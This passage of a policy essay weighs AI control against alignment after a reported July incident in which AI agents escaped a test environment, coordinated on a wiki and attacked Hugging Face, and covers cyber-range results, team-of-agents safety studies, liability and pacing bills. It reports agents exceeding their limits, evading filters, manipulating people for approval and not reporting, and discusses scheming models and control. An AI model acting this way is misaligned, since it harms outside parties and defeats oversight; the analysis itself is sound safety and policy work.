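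METR wrote a second review with much better access to Anthropic's private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger of AI speeding up its own development. METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The October verdict supports Kapoor and Narayanan's complaint that companies have neglected control. But it also means that the absence of a disaster so far is poor evidence that control works, because Anthropic's safeguards have not yet had to contain a model capable of causing one.

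### Where control research came from

In the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan present the safety community as mainly concerned with alignment, and control as the approach that companies have neglected. This is a reasonable description of how people reacted to the summer's incidents. But safety researchers, including those at Redwood, did much of the research on AI control because they feared that alignment might fail.

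Redwood was worried about "scheming", in which a model chooses the actions most likely to let it seize power eventually. Such a model might pass every test of its intentions, so Redwood looked for safeguards that would still work if the model were trying to defeat them. Building such safeguards is much harder than stopping the July agents, which made little effort to hide from people.

The same people appear on both sides of the essay's division. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood helped investigate the July attack, and Hobbhahn, whose organization tests models for deception, now writes about monitors. *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, an essay on control in the series "How do we solve the alignment problem?", argues that shaping an AI's motivations is only one part of preventing rogue behaviour, and that limiting its options can also help.

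Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with these researchers about how seriously to take the threat of a scheming model, which is a narrower dispute than alignment versus control. In 2025 they described catastrophe from an AI with the wrong aims as a speculative risk, whereas Redwood designs safeguards on the assumption that a model may already be plotting one. Both sides could support the same monitoring system and still disagree about when it is good enough. A company satisfied with catching careless agents would stop spending sooner than one that expected a model to wait for a chance to cause harm.

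The overlap helps Kapoor and Narayanan politically, because part of the safety community already wants what they are asking for. It also means that the strongest objections to control come from people who know the work well.

### Buying time

*The Case Against AI Control Research* argues that control addresses only a small part of the danger. It describes an early period in which AI becomes useful enough to transform the world, followed by superintelligence. Control research focuses on models that scheme during the early period and is not meant to work on much more powerful ones. But the post predicts that superintelligence will kill or permanently disempower humanity unless people solve certain alignment problems before building it. On this view, a company could contain every agent of the early period without preventing that outcome.

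If those assumptions are right, the objection is very strong. The worked example cannot be used to answer it, because in it ten small incidents count as worse than one large one. The average number of failures is the wrong measure if a single failure would be final.

Kapoor and Narayanan reject the assumptions. In their 2025 essay, they called superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent, and dismissed a "fast takeoff", in which AI improves too suddenly for anyone to respond. They admitted they did not know what would follow the world they described, but saw no need to plan for it yet, comparing the attempt to predicting electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The 2026 essay adds the hope that control can keep pace with each improvement in capability, with companies continuing to renew their safeguards much as they do in other areas of security.

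This answer is coherent if AI improves gradually enough to test each generation of safeguards before the next generation of models arrives. Anthropic's risk report lists among its limitations the possibility that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. The British results are a milder warning, since a single model raised the limit on the length of problems that models could solve without writing anything down from about six minutes to about 40.

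Control is also useful to people who accept the objection, because it gives alignment researchers more time and lets them work with capable models that aren't breaking into other companies' systems. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against treating control as a complete solution, which Kapoor and Narayanan don't quite do, than against funding it further.

Some safety researchers worry that if companies prevent all the small disasters for a while, the public and governments may stop worrying about alignment, and then nobody will be ready for an agent that can get past the safeguards. But a good monitor also records the attempts it stops, and those records could serve as warnings without anyone being harmed. Companies would have to publish them, though, and OpenAI did not tell the public about the German wiki until outsiders had found it.

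## Whether cyberattack is a special risk or the first of many

Kapoor and Narayanan want people to identify the serious harms AI could cause and build a defense against each one. They consider cyberattack urgent because it has "unique properties that allow agents to carry it out autonomously", and also name biological risks and military AI. They think the safety community treats rogue agents as catastrophic in themselves because it assumes the list of dangers is endless.

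That is an opponent's description. A safety researcher could make the more modest claim that the list may be finite but nobody can write it out in advance, and that an agent determined to reach a goal may find whatever is missing from it. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz takes roughly this position on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. He thinks AI's hacking abilities have become quite scary and its other abilities probably have not, but he can't be sure, and he doesn't name a second danger.

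The July attack partly supports both sides. OpenAI was running a hacking test because it already worried about cyberattacks, so the problem was not an incomplete list of risks. But the agents attacked Hugging Face largely to get past a check that did not exist, and probably no one had listed that motive.

The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because many control measures, such as keeping passwords away from agents, do not require a list of specific risks. Defending against each risk separately matters most after control has failed, when safety depends on software makers, hospitals or laboratories. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that defenses built against human criminals, such as better-protected infrastructure, would also protect people from misaligned AI.

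### What makes cyberattack unusual

An agent can carry out an entire cyberattack using only a computer, without a laboratory, vehicle or accomplice. The July agents started with a leaked password and gained administrator access without anyone's help.

Success is also easy to check, because a password either works or it doesn't. An agent can therefore find out within seconds whether an idea worked and, if it didn't, try another. This also helps developers train models to hack, because a computer can score each attempt. A legal strategy or a business plan is much harder to score, because it may take years to find out whether a decision was good.

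Finally, attempts are cheap to repeat. An agent that fails to get into a server has usually lost a few cents' worth of computing and can try the next one, whereas a burglar may be arrested after a failed break-in.

Biological attacks lack all three features to some degree. An agent can read papers and plan experiments, but somebody has to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work. Results take much longer, and a computer alone cannot confirm them. Each failure uses up supplies and may leave evidence. Defenders can therefore intervene at points that do not exist in a software attack. Kapoor and Narayanan argued in 2025 that the best points are the purchase and screening of materials, and that AI can improve the systems that screen for dangerous genetic sequences.

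This makes a biological attack by a rogue agent less likely than a cyberattack, but not necessarily less important. One successful attack could kill a great many people, and an attacker who needs to succeed only once gains less from being able to repeat attempts easily. An agent might also pay people to do the physical work or deceive them into doing it, and it will need their help less as laboratories automate.

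Military AI also depends on physical equipment, which armies own and guard. According to Inkstick's *Will AI Weapons of War Start Communicating With Each Other*, most of the autonomous weapons the American military is developing are uncrewed versions of existing weapons. One is an aircraft meant to accompany the crewed F-35 fighter, and human commanders would set and oversee its missions. Success in combat is often hard to check, because people may argue for months about whether a strike hit the right target, and no one can easily repeat a battle.

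An AI agent would not have to steal a weapon if an army had already put it in charge of one. Some American strategists favor robot swarms over uncrewed versions of familiar aircraft. The main defense is to decide carefully what to delegate to AI, which is quite different from repairing software. In a 2025 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan called military AI a real concern but did not cover it.

Mass persuasion is a harder case for the AI-as-normal-technology view. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn that groups of AI agents could manipulate beliefs across whole populations. Their co-authors include Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his warnings about superintelligence, and Gary Marcus, who objected to the talk of AI civilizations. Older networks of fake accounts repeated one script, but these swarms would have thousands of distinct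 personas and change their stories in response to feedback. Like cyberattacks, such campaigns happen on computers and are easy to repeat. Their success is harder to check, though, because counting replies to a post is easier than finding out whether anyone changed their mind.

Online fraud, like cyberattack, seems to be digital, to take few resources to attempt, and to be easy to check, since the money either arrives or does not. Cyberattack is therefore probably not unique. It is the clearest example of a larger group of harms that an agent can cause through a network connection. The list of such harms is not endless, and it can be extended by looking for others that share these three features.

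Cyberattacks can also lead to other harms. An agent that breaks into a company may obtain money, computing power, private messages or control of machinery. A safety researcher could take this as a reason to expect other kinds of harm to follow. Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that good computer security would block many of these harms at once.

### The hardest British test

The best measurement of what agents can now do alone came in December, from a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the British institute AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network. The security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weak path deliberately left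 for models to find.

Each run started on a machine that was connected to the network but had no login for the company's systems. The model had to gain administrative control of the part that held the company's research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the models received only this objective.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
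| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, had played a small part in the July attack.

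AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that in April Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's report at the time, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, described the model as a step up in a field that was improving rapidly.

The most important of AISI's many caveats is probably that the network had automatic protection on its machines but no security staff or AI system to respond to an intruder. In a real company, an alert security team would have plenty of time to notice a 15-hour attack.

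A misconfigured router also gave the models an advantage that AISI had not intended, letting them reach protected services without first breaking into the machines that were supposed to stand in the way. One of the protections built into Windows was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked updates from September onward. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment. This could have made it harder or easier to attack than a real one, since a messy network gives an attacker more to exploit, but a cloud provider may add defenses that Zero Energy did not have.

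OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off as well, so the results do not reflect what an ordinary customer could do with these models. But AISI thinks that better supporting software, larger budgets or a human guiding the model could have improved the results.

The security company Irregular reached a more reassuring conclusion about one of the same models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. It averaged 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52% on evading detection, compared with 51%. AISI's network had no defenders, so it mainly tested finding and exploiting flaws, the skill that had improved.

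OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, and AISI thinks its results support the rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is good evidence for the second ability, but one simulated network cannot establish the first.

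These results strongly support Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that cyberattack is urgent, though they don't show that any other danger will follow. They also raise a problem for anyone who plans to handle dangers one at a time, because that approach works only if the warning comes early enough to build each defense. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". If experts can misjudge the speed of progress in the domain they measure most closely, they may also begin too late on the next one.

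### Why AI could help either side

Better AI does not obviously favor either offense or defense in cybersecurity, because attackers and software makers both want to find the same flaws, whether to exploit or repair them.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence, distinguishes discovering a flaw from developing an exploit, which is a working way to take advantage of the flaw. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into a single index. On this index, Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

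Epoch AI was much less sure about discovery, because earlier models were already good at it. This affects the balance between attackers and defenders, because discovery is useful to both, while a working exploit is more useful to attackers. Exploits also help defenders somewhat, since they prove that a flaw is real. Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models and was better at judging which flaws were serious, so people could spend less time checking its reports.

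Defenders can also search for flaws before attackers do. In 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan gave the example of Google, which had added language models to its tools for testing open-source software. But the flaws must then be repaired, and users must install the updates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has 100 serious flaws, its makers repair 90 of them before any attacker looks, and a third of users are slow to install the update. Attackers can study the update to learn what it repaired, then use all 100 flaws against that third, though only the remaining ten work against everyone else.

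In September, Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can, as reported in Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. One likely reason is that an attacker loses little when an automated action goes wrong, while a defender who lets an agent change a hospital's systems might shut down the hospital. By then, software makers were releasing security patches at record rates, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared.

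The number of repairs continued to grow. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the project behind the Linux operating system had repaired more than a thousand flaws in one month (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He warned that Britain might soon face an unprecedented number of incidents. He thought AI could find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on an enormous scale, though it had not invented new ways to attack.

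Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were using software originally made for testing defenses, along with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. So far, attackers seem to be gaining more from repeating known attacks at low cost than from discovering new weaknesses, and installing updates promptly and using good passwords still help against such attacks.

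People directed these attacks, so they were not loss-of-control incidents. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. Human-directed attacks are a practical argument for the specific-risk approach, because patching a server protects it equally well against a criminal's agent and a runaway one, while a defense aimed only at the motives of OpenAI's models would not stop the criminal.

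Kapoor and Narayanan are less confident about the balance between attackers and defenders than they were in 2025, and now think it plausible that more capable agents will upset it. They accept that nobody can be certain yet, but think the evidence is strong enough for urgent action, including measures to tilt the balance back towards defenders.

### Project Glasswing

The largest such measure so far is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched with Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release and instead gave selected organizations access so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. It also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this a differential access program, in which defenders receive a capability before potential attackers do.

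Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organizations publicly recorded that spring. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that in under three weeks leading models had done the equivalent of a year's work testing its defenses.

The participants also began searching much harder, so the increase does not prove that Mythos Preview was far better than its predecessors at finding flaws. With $100 million in credits, they might have found many of the same flaws using an older model. Mythos Preview's results on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, support this suspicion. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in code that is among the most heavily checked in the world and that other AI tools had reportedly already examined. But curl is an extreme case, and most software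 has been checked far less.

Glasswing's participants found flaws that attackers might otherwise have found first, so whether the model or the money deserves the credit hardly matters for judging the program as a defense. It matters more how long the advantage lasts and who shares it. In November, about seven months after Glasswing began, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, a competing model that, with its safeguards off, could defeat AISI's hardest network. Glasswing also went mainly to large technology companies, which already had good security teams. A small hospital benefits only if its suppliers repair their products and someone at the hospital installs the updates.

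Glasswing also fits awkwardly into Kapoor and Narayanan's older distinction between resilience and nonproliferation. They generally opposed limiting who can use powerful models, but Glasswing does so to strengthen defenders, which they wanted. They may accept a temporary restriction with a definite purpose more readily than a permanent one. The defense is also narrow, because repairing a browser does not stop someone from ordering a dangerous genetic sequence.

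### What groups of agents add

The Zero Energy results suggest that a single capable agent can do a lot of damage. A swarm can search more places at once. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of getting into a system, one agent will probably fail, but the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is more than 99%. If the agents communicate, the others can follow the one that succeeds, as they did in July. They can also combine discoveries that would be useless separately. A 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues found that teams of agents exploited previously unknown flaws substantially more often than single agents did.

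Groups may also behave worse than their members would alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model, using five of Anthropic's models. In one task, the agents had to build a tool for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No tool could do both, because treatment cost $4,000 and catching that many cases meant spending at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

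In some runs a single agent built the whole tool, and in others a manager divided the work among eight programmers. The researchers ran most combinations of model and arrangement about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' tools than for the single agents' tools. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and only one to five points for the two least capable.

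Teams do not always become less safe as models improve. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of a team on another task.

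The researchers think much of the problem is diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group tends to leave a problem to someone else. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the finished tool, less likely to notice that it would harm patients, and less likely to try to fix it when they did. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. The explanation worked less well for the news recommender. An AI model sorted the behaviors, so the exact percentage is somewhat uncertain.

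Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and give one agent responsibility for meeting them, with authority to change anyone's work. Human organizations often do the same, presumably for the same reason.

The July swarm failed in a partly different way. The agents in the study did too little because they kept to their assigned jobs, while OpenAI's agents went far beyond theirs. Diffusion of responsibility could help explain why none of the July agents told a human, since some reasoned that reporting was not their task. It doesn't explain why hundreds joined the attack. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests they may have joined because reading the message board led them to think of themselves as members of a collective. The post draws on research in which a model's sense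 of identity shifted easily with the conversation. Nobody has tested the idea on the July agents.

The proposed remedy also applies only to teams that a developer has set up on purpose. OpenAI could not have appointed a safety lead for a group it did not know existed. The July agents did have an effective organizer, but that organizer was leading them the wrong way.

This research gives some support to the safety researchers, because the tasks had nothing to do with hacking. In a third set of tasks, teams running on one older model also wrote less ethical business proposals than a single agent did. A weakness that appears in medicine, news and consulting will probably not be limited to cybersecurity. But the agents failed to take enough care on tasks with conflicting goals, and none of them set out to attack anyone. All the models came from one company.

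### What would count as evidence

More cyberattacks would not settle the dispute, since both sides expect them. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. Such attacks would confirm that the danger is urgent, but they would not show whether cyberattack is a special risk or the first of many.

A better test is what agents do when they can't hack. If a developer closes every technical route to a forbidden result and the agents give up or report the problem, cyberattack would look like a specific danger with specific remedies. If they turn to bribery, fraud or blackmail instead, blocking cyberattacks would only have replaced one kind of harm with another. In the British tests from the summer, an agent whose malicious code needed a person's approval tried to manipulate people into giving it. This is only weak evidence that agents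 would turn to an unrelated kind of harm, because the manipulation was still part of a cyberattack.

Kapoor and Narayanan's approach would gain support if the next harmful behavior appeared first in tests, in a domain already on their list, and with enough time to prepare. A serious incident of a kind that no one had thought to test for would support the safety researchers' view. But companies and governments look hardest for hacking, which might partly explain a record containing only cyberattacks. The comparison will be fair only if companies and governments also test agents on tasks where the tempting shortcut is to deceive a customer or misuse someone's money.

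## Who should be responsible, and who should set the pace

Kapoor and Narayanan think AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that policymakers should make this clear. They also want standards for how AI companies govern themselves, and call such standards a key way to pace the frontier, which means limiting how fast the most capable AI systems advance. They would start with the companies, which they say have a "move fast and break things" attitude, while most people who want to slow AI down propose limits on models or training.

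### Liability when nobody intended the harm

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face, a prosecutor would have looked for criminal intent. But nobody at OpenAI intended the attack, and a court cannot punish an AI agent. Hugging Face might still be able to make OpenAI pay for its losses, because civil law often makes people pay for harm they did not intend. For example, a driver who hits a cyclist while looking at her phone owes damages.

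The driver is liable for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. To win on this basis, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it such care, did not take it, and caused losses as a result. American courts sometimes use a test from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard. Under this test, a precaution is required if its cost is lower than the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the harm:

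cost of precaution < probability of harm × size of harm

Suppose, with invented numbers, that cutting Artifactory off from the internet would have cost OpenAI $200,000 in work and delays. If there was otherwise a 5% chance of an attack causing $10 million in damage, the expected harm was $500,000, so OpenAI was negligent. If the chance was only 1%, the expected harm was $100,000, so OpenAI was not negligent, even though the attack happened.

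The argument would therefore be largely about what OpenAI should have foreseen. A team at OpenAI saw the message board in May, and before restarting the test on July 7 the company knew that agents had broken into Artifactory. Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026) are therefore too kind to OpenAI when they write, in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it*, that the agents opened unauthorized channels in May but that OpenAI did not detect the activity until mid-July. OpenAI could reply that breaking into a package store is very different from attacking another company. Hugging Face would probably have the better argument, since the store was the agents' route to the internet.

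Strict liability makes this argument unnecessary. Someone who keeps a tiger or blasts rock with dynamite generally has to pay for the injuries that result, however careful they were. Under such a rule, Hugging Face would only need to show that OpenAI's agents caused its losses, and OpenAI has acknowledged that the agents were its own.

Under a negligence rule, a company that takes every reasonable precaution owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so the law gives it no reason to run fewer agents. Under strict liability, it pays for those accidents too. If one run in a million causes $10 million in damage, each run has an expected cost of $10. A company planning millions of runs would have to consider whether they were all worth it, which makes strict liability a mild form of pacing.

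Kapoor and Narayanan's phrase "liable for what their agents do" could describe either negligence or strict liability. Their view that known methods would have prevented the July attack suits negligence, because a court could fault OpenAI for not using those methods. But they also think known methods will not be enough for more capable agents. If they are right, a company could one day take every known precaution and still harm someone, and only strict liability would require it to pay damages.

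They have good reason to want the law clarified. Product liability covers defective goods, but OpenAI never sold the research model that did most of the damage. Many American courts also limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, and much of Hugging Face's loss was probably staff time. Europe has similar problems. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a debate over who is responsible when agents cause harm during testing, before any release. The European Union proposed an AI Liability Directive but withdrew it.

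American lawmakers have avoided developer liability before. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists liability among its most controversial provisions. Three later state bills moved away from those provisions and concentrated on transparency.

This year's incidents have revived the idea of holding AI developers liable. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want AI companies to have a duty of care, a term from negligence law. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that in October Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

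OpenAI's June policy blueprint supports liability for severe harms without a blanket exemption. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the blueprint states this in a single principle and leaves others to turn it into a workable standard. It is easy for a company to support liability in general before anyone has settled the details that decide who pays.

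### What lawsuits would miss

A lawsuit comes after the harm, but the threat of one may make a company more careful beforehand. That incentive weakens when the harm could exceed what the company can pay. Suppose a company could pay at most $100 billion, and its agents have a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm to society is $10 billion, but the company expects to pay only $1 billion. It would save money by skipping a $2 billion precaution that removed the danger.

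Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer would want to inspect the company before covering it. But insurers also limit what they will pay. And if an AI takeover happened the way Cotra describes, there might be no independent court left to hear the case.

Small harms are also a problem because victims rarely sue over them. The moderator of the German wiki lost some time in June, and few people would hire a lawyer over that. Victims also can't sue a company if they don't know it was responsible. The attack on RubyGems had no public explanation for four months, until outside researchers named OpenAI as the attacker.

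### Standards for running a company

Standards apply before anyone is harmed. They could also slow a company down by requiring it to show that it can handle its current systems before it takes the next step.

When OpenAI restarted the test on July 7, the leaders of incident response did not yet understand what the agents had been doing. A rule against restarting a test until those in charge could explain the last failure would have postponed the run that led to the attack. The delay would have lasted only until OpenAI found the explanation. A well-run company could therefore move faster than a careless one, which a single speed limit for the whole industry would not allow.

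Safety engineers have long studied organizations in this way. The essay *Engineering a Safer World* applies a book of the same name, by the MIT professor Nancy Leveson, to AI. It argues that a disaster never has a single root cause, and that investigators should look "up the chain" from the machine to its designers, their managers, the company's board and the government. Leveson thinks it is much better for management to take responsibility for safety than for government to step in. But she warns that standards can take years to develop, and so may lag behind the technology.

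This is a reason to write standards about authority and communication. A rule about who can stop a test and who must hear about an alarm would probably outlast a detailed rule about package stores, which might be obsolete within months. Torreggiani and colleagues recall that steam-age industrialists also argued that rapid innovation made rules obsolete, while deadly boiler explosions remained frequent into the early 1900s.

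Companies can also meet standards only on paper. In June OpenAI had a monitoring tool, staff on call and people responsible for incident response. An inspector with a checklist might have approved all three, yet the run continued after the alarm of June 27. An inspector would have been more likely to find this weakness by simulating an escape and watching what the staff did. Kapoor and Narayanan's proposal therefore depends heavily on whether inspectors test what a company does or only read its policies.

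### Reporting and investigating incidents

Courts and inspectors both need to know what happened. Mowshowitz argues that AI companies should be required to disclose rogue AI activity. His main evidence is OpenAI's silence about the wiki incident. The company did not mention it in an August 31 reply to a letter from members of Congress, although he thinks one of their questions clearly asked about it. He calls this a cover-up. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who discovered the posts, doubts that the attack on Hugging Face would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident. This is hard to know, but a reporting requirement might at least have forced OpenAI's own teams to share what they knew with each other.

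More cases have since come to light. Torreggiani and colleagues mention that Australia revealed a breach of a government Medicare portal by an OpenAI agent in June. Researchers reported that OpenAI agents had contacted a United Nations trade data site more than 16,000 times between April and June, working around a filter meant to block them.

METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Independent researchers would lead the investigations or at least review them thoroughly. They would establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, and whether the agents deceived people or would have done something worse in other circumstances. Then they would look for the origin of the behavior in training and assess whether the developer's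 planned fix would remove it.

This would require much more access than outsiders had in August. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behavior disappeared. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggests a quicker, narrower one first to give the public the basic facts. The August investigation was closer to the narrower kind.

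METR's questions are mostly about the model. Leveson's approach would add questions about the company, such as why the incident leaders in July did not know what another team had seen in May. Someone writing standards for how companies govern themselves would need those answers most.

Air-accident investigation is a useful comparison for loss-of-control incidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates civil aviation accidents and is separate from the agency that regulates airlines and aircraft makers. Its investigators lead the work and take charge of the wreckage and flight recorders, while manufacturers assist. The Board publishes the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone. Federal law also prevents people from using its conclusions in lawsuits for damages, partly so that witnesses have less reason to hide mistakes.

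Nobody has comparable powers over AI companies. METR entered OpenAI as a guest and worked within terms the company had helped to set. The comparison also suggests a rule about preserving evidence. Unlike a crashed plane, an AI model can be run again for an investigation, but only if the company preserves access to it. OpenAI had not done this for the main model.

AI incidents are easier to hide than plane crashes. Thousands of messages on a neglected wiki went unnoticed by the public for months, so AI companies need a stronger duty to report. AI incidents may also be too numerous to investigate individually. In May, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 cases in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. A law would need a threshold for a full inquiry, and one based on damage would exclude the wiki incident. A better test would be whether agents knowingly broke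 their limits and reached systems outside the company.

Liability can discourage disclosure, since anything a company reports could help someone sue it. Lawmakers could follow the aviation model by keeping an investigator's conclusions out of court while letting victims use the underlying facts. They could also make the penalty for failing to report larger than the likely cost of a lawsuit.

### Other ways to set the pace

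The phrase "pace the frontier" became common after AI company employees published a statement on July 28. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. More than 1,300 people eventually signed, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The statement calls for an international effort on technical and governance tools to pace automated AI development, in which AI does much of the research. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

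OpenAI supported the letter as a company. It wrote that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a different reason after the attack on Hugging Face, which he said had forced the company to pause training its own models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI may need to be paced to give society "enough time" to "harden" around new capabilities. The dilemma in the headline is that each company might prefer that they all slow down, but none wants to slow down alone.

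Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Kapoor and Narayanan think the essay reflects a concern that safety efforts are not keeping up with capabilities. In Part 2, published in November, Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

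Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made their own proposal on November 30. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as a call for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure is perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text.

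Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thinks a limit based on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the kind of training that safety researchers blame for the July attack.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, rejected Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", according to the December Axios article *AI leaders beg*. Regulatory capture means an industry shapes the rules, or the regulator, to suit itself. Large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than smaller competitors, so the charge is worth taking seriously even when the people proposing the rules are sincere.

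A draft bill that Anthropic circulated privately in October gives the charge some support. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. It would also let AI companies pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results, and would override some state rules. The damage at Hugging Face was far below that threshold, though a regulator might have argued that the same agents could soon do something much worse.

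Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. But Amodei's later outline includes a power to block training, which would also restrict Anthropic's own plans. The October draft looks more like regulatory capture than the plan Sacks was criticizing does.

These limits on capability would not have fixed OpenAI's test environment. If the company had reached the same models a year later, the agents would still have found a shared login and a route to the internet, unless someone had removed both in the meantime. A slower pace gives companies time to fix such flaws, but they also need a reason to do the work. Kapoor and Narayanan's standards address that need more directly, but they do less about the danger that capabilities will outgrow every available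 safeguard, which is the main worry of many supporters of a slowdown.

### The three bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on the most advanced AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The comparison below is from Hashim and colleagues, except for the entry on the CLAIM Act, which is from Wu.

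| Bill | Inspectors | Power to block | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (revised) | Independent verification organizations | Yes, but no binding federal safety standards | In Trahan's separate CLAIM Act draft |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organizations | Models need approval before release | No regime reported |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block release and issue emergency orders | Developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

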